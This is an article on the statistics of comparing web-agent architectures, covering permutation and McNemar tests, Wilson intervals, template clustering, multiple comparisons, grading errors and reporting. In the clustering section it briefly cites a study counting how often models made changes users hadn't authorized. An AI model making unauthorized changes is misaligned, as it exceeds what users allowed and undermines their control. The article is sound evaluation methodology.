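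A permutation test measures how often a lead at least as large as the observed one would arise if the labels "A" and "B" were arbitrary, so that each difference could equally have had the opposite sign. Suppose A's reward minus B's on six tasks is 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and 0, for a total of 1.25. The signs of the five nonzero differences can be arranged in 32 ways. Four give a total of 1.25 or more, and four give −1.25 or less. The p-value, the probability of a lead at least this large in either direction if the labels are arbitrary, is therefore 8/32, or 0.25. A's average lead of 0.21 on these six tasks is thus weak evidence of a difference between the architectures. With 200 tasks there are too many arrangements to list, so a program samples about 10,000 at random.

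### McNemar's test for success and failure

When each task is scored as success or failure, only the tasks that exactly one architecture solves can show which is better. Here is an invented result on 200 tasks.

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 60 | 30 |
| A fails | 18 | 92 |

A completes 90 tasks and B completes 78, so A leads by 12 tasks, or 6 percentage points. They disagree on 48 tasks. McNemar's test treats each of these as a coin toss, since equally good architectures should win about 24 each. The usual formula, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for comparing agents, is

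$$\chi^2 = \frac{(\lvert 30 - 18\rvert - 1)^2}{30 + 18} = 2.52$$

The p-value is 0.11, and an exact binomial test gives the same figure. Two equally good architectures would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine. With 48 disagreements, A would have to win 32 to 16, an 8-point lead, for the difference to be significant.

The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from −0.7 to 12.7 points, so the results are consistent with both no improvement and a very large one. The p-value of 0.11 therefore doesn't show that the architectures are equal.

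The paired standard error here is 3.4 points. A reader who knows only the two success rates has to treat the runs as independent, which gives a standard error of 4.9 points and a p-value of 0.22.

The same two totals can also give very different p-values depending on how many tasks both agents solved. In *MAG*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a small web agent to complete tasks and write instructions for users as it went. Extra training raised its success rate on 174 WebArena tasks from 6.9% to 13.2%, or from 12 tasks to 23. If the improved agent solved the original 12 and 11 more, the p-value is 0.001. If the two sets of solved tasks had nothing in common, it is 0.09. Gan and colleagues made paired task comparisons, which resolve this, but readers can't work out the p-value when a paper reports only the success rates.

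### What one run of each architecture leaves out

McNemar's test on single runs accounts for luck, as long as luck on one task is independent of luck on another, but it can't identify which of the 48 disagreements reflect a lasting difference. With a within-task variance of 0.07, which is typical of the WebArena results in the previous section, two runs of the same agent would disagree on about 28 of 200 tasks. Someone who studies the 30 tasks that only A solved to learn why it did better will therefore probably be trying to explain many results that were due to luck.

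The test also doesn't account for anything that affects a whole run, such as a slow website or a model update. B may then lose on many tasks for the same reason, but the p-value is calculated as if each loss were independent. Alternating the architectures task by task and repeating the experiment on another day give some protection.

Each architecture also has only one implementation. Another researcher who built one from the same description would write a different prompt and choose different worked examples. A small p-value is therefore much stronger evidence of a difference between the two implementations than between the architectures themselves.

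### Bowyer and colleagues on small benchmarks

Most of the intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results has an approximately normal (bell-shaped) distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this approximation is unreliable on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks.

A simulation study tested how often different kinds of 95% confidence interval contain the true success rate on small benchmarks. It drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 artificial benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

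The normal interval fails because its width is calculated from the variance observed in the data. If an agent fails all 20 tasks in a small test, the observed variance is zero, so the interval has zero width, as if the agent were certain to fail every task. A bootstrap interval has the same problem, because resampling 20 failures only produces more failures. When the observed success rate is close to 0% or 100%, the normal interval can also extend below 0% or above 100%.

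For a single success rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, each of which takes a line or two of code. The Wilson interval contains every success rate that is statistically compatible with the result, with the standard error calculated from each candidate rate instead of estimated from the data. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. After *S* successes in *N* tasks, the probability distribution over success rates becomes a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *S* and 1 + *N* − *S*, and the interval is its middle 95%.

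For two models on the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian model that allows their results to correlate and gives the probability that one model is better. A simpler version looks only at the 48 disagreements and treats every split as equally likely beforehand. It gives a probability of about 96% that A is better than B. This figure comes from the same 30 and 18 tasks as the p-value of 0.11, although it sounds far more convincing. It also assumes that a large advantage is no less likely than a small one, which is optimistic for a new prompt.

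The simulations stop at a sample size of 100, and the paper deliberately doesn't name a size at which the normal approximation becomes safe, but coverage at 200 tasks can be calculated. A normal 95% interval contains the true success rate 94.4% of the time if that rate is 50%, and 92.6% of the time if it is 5%. For an agent that completes 90 of 200 tasks, the normal interval is 38.1% to 51.9% and the Wilson interval is 38.3% to 51.9%. For one that completes 2, the normal interval is −0.4% to 2.4% and the Wilson interval is 0.3% to 3.6%.

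So the warning hardly matters for an agent that completes a moderate share of 200 tasks, but other counts in the same experiment can be much smaller. If A solves five tasks that B fails, and B solves none that A fails, the normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.02 for the difference. The exact test gives 0.06, because five coin tosses all land the same way one time in sixteen. The same problem arises when a paper splits 200 WebShop tasks into six complexity levels of about 33 each. Exact tests and Wilson intervals take no extra work, so researchers may as well use them for all success rates. The Wilson interval doesn't apply to average reward, for which a permutation test is sensible.

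### Tasks that share a template

All of these tests assume that the tasks are independent, but tasks built from the same template tend to have similar results. Lee and colleagues give an example of two such tasks from WebArena, which both ask for best-selling products and differ only in the year and the number of products.

The cost of such groups depends on their size and on how similar their results are. If each template supplies *m* tasks and results within a template correlate at ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor called the design effect:

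$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 2.3 \times 0.4 = 1.92$$

WebArena reports an average of 3.3 tasks per template. If we assume a correlation of 0.4 between tasks from the same template, 200 tasks carry as much information as 200/1.92, or about 104, independent ones. If the same correlation holds for the differences between two architectures, the minimum detectable difference rises from 0.079 to 0.110.

Published counts of WebArena's templates differ. Zhou and colleagues report 241 for the 812 tasks, but they also describe testing people on one task from each of "the 170 templates". Lee and colleagues count 190. With 190 templates, there would be an average of 4.3 tasks per template, and 200 tasks would give about as much information as 87 independent tasks. Researchers should count the templates in their version of the task file.

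The figure of 104 applies if a subset includes every task from about 60 templates. If 200 tasks were instead drawn at random from all 812, and the 241 templates were similar in size, each chosen task would share its template with only 0.6 others on average, and the 200 would be worth about 160 independent tasks. Choosing at most one task per template avoids shared templates entirely, though it gives small templates as much weight as large ones.

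The correlation of 0.4 is a guess, and the true value could be quite different. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* found 0.74 for variants of the same school mathematics problem, but only about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same repository. For the mathematics problems, a score on 100 variants from 10 templates had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates. WebArena's correlation is probably between 0.04 and 0.74. GPT-4 completed every task in only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues examined. "Fork metaseq" and "Fork all repos from Facebook" share a template, but the second takes much more work.

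Researchers can avoid guessing by calculating a clustered standard error from the results:

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{templates}} \Big(\sum_{\text{tasks}} (D_i - \bar{D})\Big)^2}$$

*D<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between the two architectures on one task, and *D̄* is the average difference. The formula adds up the deviations from *D̄* within each template, then squares each sum. If A beats B by more than usual on every task from a template, the deviations have the same sign and the standard error grows. Deviations with opposite signs cancel. A bootstrap can also account for this dependence within templates by drawing whole templates, and a permutation test can do so by flipping all the signs in a template together.

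Adjusting for tasks that share a template can raise the standard error by more than pairing lowers it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks from 47 templates and counted how often they made changes that the user hadn't authorized. DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 23.9% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. The 95% interval for the difference, computed by resampling whole templates, was 8.9 to 24.8 points, which implies a standard error of about 4.1 points. Treating the tasks as independent and ignoring the pairing would give 3.5 points.

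*LEAF* (2026), a benchmark for robot agents, has 40 tasks with three versions of each. Its tests between models group the versions by task, but its comparison of two scaffolds, which succeeded on 108 and 101 of the 120 versions, doesn't account for this grouping. If the better scaffold won on seven versions and lost on none, treating the versions as separate tasks would give a p-value of 0.016. If those seven wins all came from three tasks, flipping signs by task would give 0.25.

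Clustered methods need enough groups to be accurate. In the mathematics experiment, intervals from drawing whole templates contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. With 10 templates, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only 51% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that clustered standard errors are too small on small benchmarks, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave accurate intervals at every size they tried.

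Other web benchmarks have similar groups. *WebChoreArena* (2025) uses 117 templates with about 4.5 tasks each. *TimeWarp* avoids templates because they tend to produce redundant tasks, but it creates its 1,386 tasks by pairing 231 goals with six versions of each environment, so the six tasks that share a goal belong in one group. *WebArena Verified*, a corrected edition of WebArena, averages results within each template before combining the averages across templates.

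### Six architectures make fifteen comparisons

Testing six architectures on one model allows 15 pairwise comparisons. If all six are equally good and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one pair will look significantly different is about 37%. The comparisons are not independent, because each architecture appears in five of them. If they were, the chance would be 54%. Reporting both average reward and success rate doubles the number of comparisons to 30.

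Picking the winner also introduces the winner's curse, described earlier for versions of a prompt. For six candidates, the multiplier in Messing's formula is 1.27. If six equally good architectures each have a standard error of 0.028 and independent errors, the top scorer will look about 0.036 better than it is. Running them all on the same tasks makes their errors correlate, which reduces the inflation. At a correlation of 0.5, the inflation is 0.036 × √0.5, or about 0.025.

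Holm's method is a simple correction for many comparisons that sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 15 comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/15 (0.0033), the next below 0.05/14, and so on. The first one that misses its threshold and all those after it count as not significant. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less, whether or not the comparisons are independent. *LEAF* uses it for its model comparisons.

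We can apply the Holm correction to the six comparisons between xLAM and GPT-4 in the AgentOhana table. The gaps with PlanReAct, ReAct and PlanAct are 4.1, 3.8 and 3.1 standard errors, with p-values of 0.00004, 0.0001 and 0.002. All three p-values are below their thresholds of 0.0083, 0.010 and 0.0125, so these gaps remain significant. The other three gaps were not significant even before the correction.

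The correction makes small improvements harder to detect. With 15 comparisons on 200 tasks, the minimum detectable difference rises from 0.079 to about 0.107 for a comparison that has to meet the strictest threshold. Detecting a difference of 0.079 at that threshold would take about 364 tasks.

A permutation test can be slightly less strict because it takes the correlations into account. A program shuffles each task's six rewards among the architectures, then records the largest gap between any two architectures' averages. It repeats this thousands of times, and an observed gap counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of the recorded gaps. In the running example, the threshold would be about 0.081, compared with 0.083 for the strictest step of Holm's method and 0.055 for a single comparison.

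A team can avoid most of this loss of sensitivity by naming its main comparison before running anything. A paper that proposes one new architecture would naturally compare it with the strongest existing one, on one model and one metric. That single comparison needs no correction, and the team can still report the others as exploratory. Comparing the new architecture with each of the five others is a compromise between testing one pair and testing every pair, with a minimum detectable difference of about 0.097.

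Researchers have to choose which two configurations to compare before they see the results. A researcher who looks at all 15 gaps and tests only the largest has still made 15 comparisons. A dated public plan lets readers check when the researchers chose. It should name the two configurations, the metric, the tasks, the number of runs and the test.

If a team doesn't know in advance which architecture is most promising, it can use one set of tasks to choose and another to confirm. On WebShop, it could run all six architectures on 200 tasks, then compare the best two on the remaining 700. The second test would need no correction for the other 14 pairs and could detect a gap of about 0.042. Its estimate of the lead would also avoid the upward bias that comes from picking the winner and measuring its lead on the same tasks.

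## Grading errors and unequal test conditions

The tests in the previous section take each task's score as given and check whether luck could explain the gap between the architectures. They can't detect whether the grader misjudged one architecture more often than the other, or whether one architecture had a better prompt or more steps. Adding tasks doesn't fix these problems, because they affect the new tasks too.

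### How a strict checker creates a gap

Suppose architectures A and B each complete 120 of 200 tasks, including 60 of the 100 that require answering a question and 60 of the 100 that require changing a website. A's prompt includes an instruction to reply with the answer alone. B's prompt doesn't, so B often replies in full sentences, and a checker that requires an exact match rejects 24 of its 60 correct answers. A scores 60% and B scores 48%, although both completed the same number of tasks.

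If the two runs are independent, the 12-point gap is 2.4 standard errors. With 900 tasks, the same gap would be 5.1 standard errors, so adding tasks would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

A wrong verdict by the program, model or person that grades an attempt is an evaluator error. If *s* is the true success rate, *f* the share of successes that the grader rejects and *g* the share of failures that it accepts, then

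$$\text{measured success rate} = s(1-f) + (1-s)g$$

When *f* and *g* are the same for both architectures, the measured gap is on average the true gap multiplied by 1 − *f* − *g*. Such errors shrink the gap but don't reverse it unless *f* + *g* exceeds 1. Grading errors usually place a worse architecture above a better one only when *f* or *g* differs between them, as in the example, where *f* is 0 for A and 0.2 for B.

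WebShop avoids this particular problem because it grades only the purchase.

### Expert verdicts on 1,302 attempts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) collected 1,302 attempts at tasks from five web benchmarks, made by agents using four different models and the same scaffold. Six experts on web agents judged whether each attempt had succeeded. A second expert regraded GPT-4o's WebArena attempts and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

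The benchmarks' rule-based checkers passed only 55.9% of the successful attempts. In one WebArena task, a user asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers in a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails, because the checker accepts only the park's name. About 16% of the attempts the checkers passed were actually failures.

These are the WebArena success rates according to the experts, the rules and a judge based on GPT-4o:

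| Agent's model | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

Claude leads Qwen by 22 points in the experts' grading, but by only one task under the rules. GPT-4o is 9 points ahead of Qwen in the experts' grading, but behind it under the rules. The percentages imply only 78 tasks per agent, too few to show whether GPT-4o or Qwen is better. But both gradings cover the same attempts, so luck in the agents' runs can't explain why the order changed. GPT-4o has 33 successes in the experts' grading and 20 under the rules, while Qwen has 26 and 23. A difference in how the two models phrase their answers could produce this pattern, and so could a difference between two architectures' prompts.

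For all four agents combined, the published percentages imply that the rules missed 55 of 119 successes and passed 17 of 191 failures, so *f* is about 0.46 and *g* is about 0.09. If two architectures shared those error rates, a true lead of 10 points would appear as about 4.5 points.

Judges based on language models missed fewer successes but passed more failures. Lù and colleagues tested 12 of them, and at least 30% of the attempts that each one passed were failures. The judges tended to accept what the agent had written as true. In one task the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, and the agent put it in the basket and stopped. The judge passed the attempt on the grounds that the agent had bought the cereal. A judge that reads the agent's thoughts could therefore favour an architecture that writes them out over one that only acts, even if both complete the same tasks, because the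 written thoughts give it more false claims to accept.

### Two audits of recorded failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models labelled all of them, and two groups of people then independently labelled 104, including every attempt on which the models had disagreed. According to the final labels, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases the checker had rejected a success, and in 7 the task was impossible or was blocked by something outside the agent's control.

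Of the 23 WebArena failures in the sample, 5 were successes that the checker had rejected. In one, the agent had correctly listed the five posts in a forum's top ten that recommended a single book. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for WebArena's share of wrong failure verdicts runs from about 10% to 42%. The result fits the expert labels in the AgentRewardBench collection, which imply that 24% of WebArena's failure verdicts were wrong, but the 23 attempts come from that collection, so they aren't independent evidence. On WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks that checks database records, the audit found no wrong verdicts in 24 failures.

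Labellers also disagree about what counts as a success. On the 104 attempts that everyone labelled, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% according to one of the language models to 20.2% according to one of the human groups. Without screenshots, the two models found fewer successful attempts that had been graded as failures, 8 and 6, down from 14 and 10.

A second audit compared versions of the same agent, so it shows how grading errors affect the difference between their scores. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran a GPT-5.5 agent with a memory module on all 165 tasks of a smaller edition of WebArena. They tested it with and without written guides to the steps involved, at limits of 15 and 25 steps. Reviewers then checked the recorded failures and changed a verdict only if the site's state, the screenshots or the final answer showed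 that the agent had done the task.

| Setting | Successes according to the checker | Successes after review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no guide | 49 | 58 |
| 15 steps, with guide | 49 | 61 |
| 25 steps, no guide | 43 | 57 |
| 25 steps, with guide | 51 | 63 |

After review, a tie at 15 steps became a three-task lead for the agent with the guide, and its lead at 25 steps shrank from eight tasks to six. Neither reviewed lead is significant, with exact p-values of 0.58 and 0.39. The paper reports 0.549 for the first, which is the value for the 143 tasks that had a guide. The checker's errors had a larger effect on the comparison of step limits. Without the guide, the agent appeared to complete six fewer tasks with 25 steps than with 15, but after review the difference was only one task.

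Both audits covered only failures, so they could only raise scores, which can overstate success rates. In AgentRewardBench's WebArena results, correcting the 55 missed successes but not the 17 false passes would raise the overall success rate from 26% to 44%, above the experts' figure of 38%.

A team comparing two architectures should review passes as well as failures, without knowing which architecture made each attempt. The tasks where the verdicts differ are a good place to start, because the whole measured gap comes from them. Reviewers also need a random sample of the tasks where the verdicts match, since a wrong verdict there can hide a real difference.

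### Broken tasks

Some tasks are faulty whichever agent attempts them. To estimate how high a WebArena score could go, *WebChoreArena* ran three models with the same scaffold on the 684 tasks that don't use the map site. All three models failed the same 229 tasks. The paper judged about 134 of these to be faulty, 75 because of errors or ambiguity in the task and 59 because of the grading. That is about a fifth of the 684, so it expects scores to level off at around 80%.

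Faults that make every agent fail lower all the scores without reordering them, but they make gaps between agents harder to detect. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible to pass, a true lead of 5 points across all tasks would typically appear as 4, and detecting it would take about 56% more tasks if the variance stayed the same.

The review left out the 455 tasks that at least one agent had passed, where faults that favour one agent over another are more likely. One flawed task shows how a fault could do this. It asks the agent to buy the highest-rated product under $20 in a category, but the reference answer is that the site can't sort by rating and has too many products to check. An agent that bought a product with a 100% rating failed, while one that gave up and explained why could have passed.

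WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites, has faults similar to WebArena's. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited it in *Emergence WebVoyager* and found ambiguous tasks and inconsistent test procedures.

### What WebArena Verified repaired

When teams repair a benchmark in different ways, their scores are no longer comparable. In *Surfer 2*, Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) corrected 71 WebArena tasks and replaced text matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. Their agent scored 69.6% with the task corrections and 67.4% without them. They describe the lower score as still better than the previous record, but it also relies on a language model as the judge, so any difference from scores given by the original checker could come from the grader as well as the agent.

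*WebArena Verified* provides a common set of corrections. It audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions, fixed checks that didn't match the task, and changed the grading in three ways.

The first change is to how the checker compares answers. Andreux and colleagues count 45 tasks in the original WebArena that require an exact match and 176 that only require the answer to contain certain text. A wordy agent can fail an exact-match task even when its answer is correct, and it can pass a text-inclusion task with a wrong answer that happens to contain the required words. The new checker considers the type of answer and ignores harmless differences in format.

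Second, agents must return answers in a fixed structure with an explicit status code. In an example from ServiceNow, the software company that maintains the benchmark, the answer is a list of airports, and the instructions now specify name, state and zip code fields for each one. Agents no longer have to guess the format, but an architecture that can't follow it will still lose points, so both architectures need the same format instructions.

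Third, for tasks that change something on a site, the checker verifies the site's stored data. The evaluators in ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* are deterministic, so the same record of an attempt always gets the same verdict. They use the agent's response and a log of its network traffic. A team that keeps these logs can regrade both architectures after a correction without rerunning either.

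### Conditions that must match

Even with perfect grading, a gap in scores reflects every difference between the two runs. In *Surfer 2*, Andreux and colleagues argue that using models without task-specific training isolates the contribution of their architecture. A comparison with earlier systems can isolate it only if those systems used the same models, and Surfer 2 combines several, including o3 for planning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for acting.

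Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, came closer to isolating one factor. They kept the scaffold, prompt budget and available actions fixed and varied how the agent saw the page. But the screenshot-only version had to click by screen position, and those clicks were much less likely to register than clicks on numbered elements, so part of its score reflects the clicking mechanism.

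Before crediting a gap to the architecture, researchers should match these conditions:

- Model version: both architectures should use the same dated release. The *WebChoreArena* experiments used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o because newer versions tended to make agents answer too early.
- Prompts and worked examples: both should get the same hints about the sites and the same amount of tuning. Andreux and colleagues report that minor wording changes moved accuracy by 5% to 10%. If worked examples are part of one design, as in ReAct, the result applies to the design and its examples together.
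- Step limit: a step should mean the same thing for both. *WebChoreArena* gave two scaffolds 50 steps each, but BrowserGym could take several actions per step and AgentOccam only one. With GPT-4o, their temperatures were also different, at 0.1 and 0.5.
- Context length: both should have the same input limit. Lù and colleagues capped every agent at 40,000 input tokens.
- Retries: both should get the same number of attempts. Surfer 2's score rose from 69.6% to 84.9% when a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Wei and colleagues found that simply running the same configuration again solved a further 4.9% to 7.6% of the tasks.

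Token budgets and site state also need to match, but they are harder to control.

### Token budgets

An architecture with a planner or memory module makes extra model calls. If it beats a plain agent with the same step limit, the gain may come from the extra computation, which the plain agent could have used for more steps.

Hajimiri and colleagues compared a plain agent with three scaffolds that add modules to it. They limited each scaffold to 10 steps and gave the plain agent 15, but the plain agent typically still used no more tokens than the scaffolds did. According to Wei and colleagues, the reported gains of several memory and skill modules disappeared in this comparison.

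The token budgets were only approximately matched. Agents use different numbers of tokens on different tasks, the three scaffolds had different totals, and there is no obvious way to divide one budget between an agent and its modules. The plain agent also had rules that trimmed pages before it read them. If the other scaffolds read untrimmed pages, some of the plain agent's success may have come from the trimming.

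Whether to compare agents at equal steps or equal tokens depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that pays by the token will care about performance at equal tokens. A researcher who wants to know whether a memory module helps at all may reasonably let the agent with the module use more tokens, but should also test a plain agent that is allowed the same number of tokens.

### Leftover site state

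If the site isn't reset between runs, one architecture's changes can affect another's score. For example, if a task asks the agent to subscribe to a forum and architecture A does so, B can then pass without doing anything, because the checker finds A's subscription. In other tasks A's changes could make B fail, such as by altering the number of orders it has to count. This bias depends on which architecture runs first, so it can change their ranking, and repeating the experiment in the same order won't remove it.

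Wei and colleagues found that six of their agents' successes were due to changes that earlier attempts had left on the site. Excluding those successes reversed one of the study's conclusions. Gan and colleagues reset the WebArena-Lite sites before each evaluation but still found at least one task that the preceding run may have affected. Restoring the sites before every task is safer but slower. If that isn't practical, alternating which architecture goes first at least stops the bias from always favouring the same one.

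One easy check is to run an agent that does nothing and investigate any task it passes. The cause may be leftover state or a faulty checker. Wei and colleagues excluded one task because of a faulty checker. The task required the agent to subscribe to a forum, but the checker only confirmed that three other forums were missing from the sidebar, so an agent could pass without doing anything.

### A reversal that wasn't between agent architectures

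Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* that the ranking of two "controllers" on WebArena Verified reversed when test conditions changed. The controllers were two ways of managing the test runs, not two agent architectures. One discards invalid or outdated results, such as attempts with no final verdict. The other adjusts how many attempts run at once when a queue builds up for the checker.

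The score also depended on speed, because it was the area under a curve of reward against elapsed time rather than a success rate. With one of the two programs used to serve the model, the filter scored 0.052 and the scheduler 0.045 under clean conditions. Under moderate load on live sites, the filter fell to 0.035 while the scheduler stayed at 0.045.

The order reversed in all 12 combinations of two serving programs, two random seeds and three budgets. All 12 used the same nine tasks, so they aren't independent confirmations. Zhong and colleagues limit their claim to the combinations they tested and don't present either controller as a new agent design. The study is good evidence that load can change which way of managing runs scores better, but it didn't test whether load changes the ranking of designs such as ReAct and PlanAct.

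## What to report and how to word the claim

Readers can check a claimed gain only against what the paper reports. The AgentOhana table gives 42 average rewards but no success rates, error bars or number of runs, so readers have to work with bounds. Some newer papers omit them too. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a blog post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, argues that the statistical tools already exist but researchers have adopted them unevenly.

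### Four comparisons of web agents

*Fleet of Agents* (Potamitis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) runs several copies of an agent on the same task. Every few steps, it duplicates the more promising attempts and tends to drop the others. The paper compares this with LATS, an older method that searches a tree of possible actions.

*WebNavigator* (2026) uses a program to map each website in advance, so its agent can jump straight to the page it needs. The paper's closest comparison is with AgentOccam, which the team reran with the same model, GPT-4o.

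*Reward-Driven LLM Agent Workflows* (Ali and Tseng, 2026) adds a second model that can veto an action before the agent carries it out. Its main baseline is ReAct.

The table also includes the page-rewriting model that Lee and colleagues trained, tested here with Gemini-1.5-flash. The values in the last column assume that the two averages are independent.

| Paper | Tasks | How chosen | Runs | Error bars | Claimed gain | Gap in standard errors |
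|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potamitis and colleagues | 50, WebShop | Numbers 5 to 54 after a shuffle | Five, according to the text | None in the WebShop tables | Average reward 0.756 against 0.661 | At least 1.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 500, WebShop | The whole test set | Not given with the results | None | Success rate 62.8% against 43.6% | 6.2 |
| *WebNavigator* | 812, WebArena | The whole benchmark | Not given with the results | None | Success rate 49.9% against 42.9% | 2.8 |
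| Ali and Tseng | 500, WebShop | "Randomly sampled" from the test set | Not given with the results | None | Success rate 65.8% against 42.3% | 7.7 |

Four papers illustrate reporting practices but can't show how common those practices are. Some recent papers do more. For instance, Hajimiri et al. and Ye et al. each ran their web agents three times.

A claim reported without an error bar can still be correct. The two gains measured on 500 tasks are so large that chance is unlikely to explain either. Whether the test conditions matched is a bigger concern.

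The result on 50 tasks is less certain. The standard error of that gap could be as large as 0.090, almost the size of the gap, though a paired comparison might still show that the lead is real. The difference in cost is much clearer. Fleet of Agents cost $1.68, while LATS cost $232.27, about 138 times as much. That would be a strong reason to choose Fleet of Agents even if the two were equally good at shopping.

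For WebNavigator, the gap is 2.8 standard errors if the 812 tasks are independent. If results on tasks from the same template correlate at 0.4, as in the earlier example, the gap falls to about 2.0, although a paired comparison would probably raise it again.

### A headline from 48 tasks

The abstract of *WebNavigator* emphasizes a different number, the agent's 72.9% success rate on WebArena tasks that involve more than one site, which it describes as "more than doubling the performance of enterprise-level agents". The comparison is with CUGA, an agent that scored 35.4%. These percentages match 35 and 17 successes out of 48 tasks, or about 6% of the benchmark.

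On all 812 tasks, WebNavigator scored 63.3% and CUGA scored 61.7%. The 1.6-point lead is only 0.7 standard errors, and CUGA did better on the shopping and map sites. WebNavigator also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the results table lists no model for CUGA, so a reader can't tell how much of any difference comes from WebNavigator's map.

The gap on the 48 tasks is about four standard errors, too large to dismiss as luck. It also makes sense to expect the biggest gains on these tasks, since an agent on one site can't see what the others contain. But someone who reads only the abstract wouldn't learn that the two agents are nearly tied on the full benchmark.

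### When a sample size "guarantees" significance

Ali and Tseng say they used 500 episodes "to guarantee statistical significance". No number of tasks can guarantee significance, because it also depends on how large the difference is. With success rates near 50% and independent results, a comparison on 500 tasks would detect a true gap of 9 points about 80% of the time, but would usually miss a 3-point gap.

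Their ReAct success rate is also unclear, because 42.3% of 500 tasks is 211.5 tasks. The score could be an average over two or more runs, or some attempts could be missing, but the paper doesn't say. ReAct's 54.1% on 500 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household, has the same problem. Half a task makes no difference to a 23-point gap, but readers need to know how many attempts the percentage is based on.

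### Reruns and error bars on a shared leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* was meant to fix many of these reporting problems. Its shared software runs agents in parallel on hundreds of machines and logs every model call. The project's first paper reported 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000.

The project's *Online Mind2Web* page lists the number of runs for each entry and has a place for error bars, but all 22 entries have only one run, so none has an error bar. Ndzomga notes that the project generally ran each combination of scaffold and model only once.

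GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold ranks first on the page at 42.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use is second at 40.0%. On 300 tasks, that gap is 0.6 standard errors if the results are independent. The leader is within two standard errors of each of the next eight entries, so these results aren't enough to tell which of the top nine is best.

If an entry had several runs, the error bar would extend from its lowest score to its highest. The page labels this range a confidence interval, but a confidence interval usually narrows as runs are added, while this range can only stay the same or widen. With two runs, the range misses the agent's long-run median score half the time, when both scores land on the same side of it. With five runs, it misses the median about 6% of the time. The range also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

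The project has paused adding new models to the leaderboard while it works on measuring reliability.

### What the evaluations cost

The cheapest benchmark in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* paper cost an average of $13 per evaluation, and Online-Mind2Web averaged over $450. The team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online-Mind2Web because they estimated the run would cost about $20,000.

Some of the published costs are too high. According to a notice dated October 5, 2026 on the *Online Mind2Web* page, the software counted some model responses twice. This exactly doubled the costs and token counts of the affected models but left the others correct. The project has not yet recalculated the doubled figures. The listed costs also don't include discounts for cached text.

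This matters for cost comparisons. The paper reports that Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost nine times as much as SeeAct with GPT-5, at $1,577 against $171. The true ratio would be 4.6 if the error affected only the Claude figure, or 18 if it affected only the GPT-5 figure. Claude's run was much more expensive in either case, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

### Whether small laboratories can afford repeats

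Repeated runs can cost too much. The 22 entries on the *Online Mind2Web* page cost $9,943 in total at the listed prices. Running each five times would have cost almost $50,000, more than the project's original budget for all nine benchmarks. Even if every listed cost were double the true one, the five runs would have cost about $25,000. Ndzomga describes such costs as a barrier for independent researchers and small laboratories.

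The objection is strongest for methods like LATS, which cost $4.65 per WebShop task. Running it on all 500 test tasks would cost about $2,300 for one run and about $11,600 for five. Potamitis and colleagues ran their GPT-4 experiments only once because of the cost, and used the cheaper GPT-3.5 for WebShop.

But the cost of the most expensive method shouldn't limit the sample size for every comparison. Fleet of Agents cost about 3.4 cents per WebShop task and ReAct about a third of a cent. At those prices, running both on all 500 test tasks five times would have cost about $93. The team could have kept the comparison with LATS at 50 tasks and tested the cheaper methods on many more.

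Repeating only a random 100 tasks, as suggested earlier for WebShop, is even cheaper. It would cost about $92 on Online-Mind2Web, where the median run costs $276 at the leaderboard's prices.

A team can save more money by reusing another team's baseline. If the earlier team published its results for each task, the new team needs to pay only for its own agent's attempts. This works best on a fixed simulation like WebShop. On live sites the old results may be out of date, and on any benchmark the model behind the baseline may have changed.

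A team with one run of each architecture on the same tasks can calculate a paired interval, publish the individual results and word its claim carefully at no extra cost. So I think cost is a good excuse for having only one run, but not for leaving out the interval. Unfortunately, small laboratories will more often have to settle for weaker claims, because they can afford fewer runs and their estimates will be less precise.

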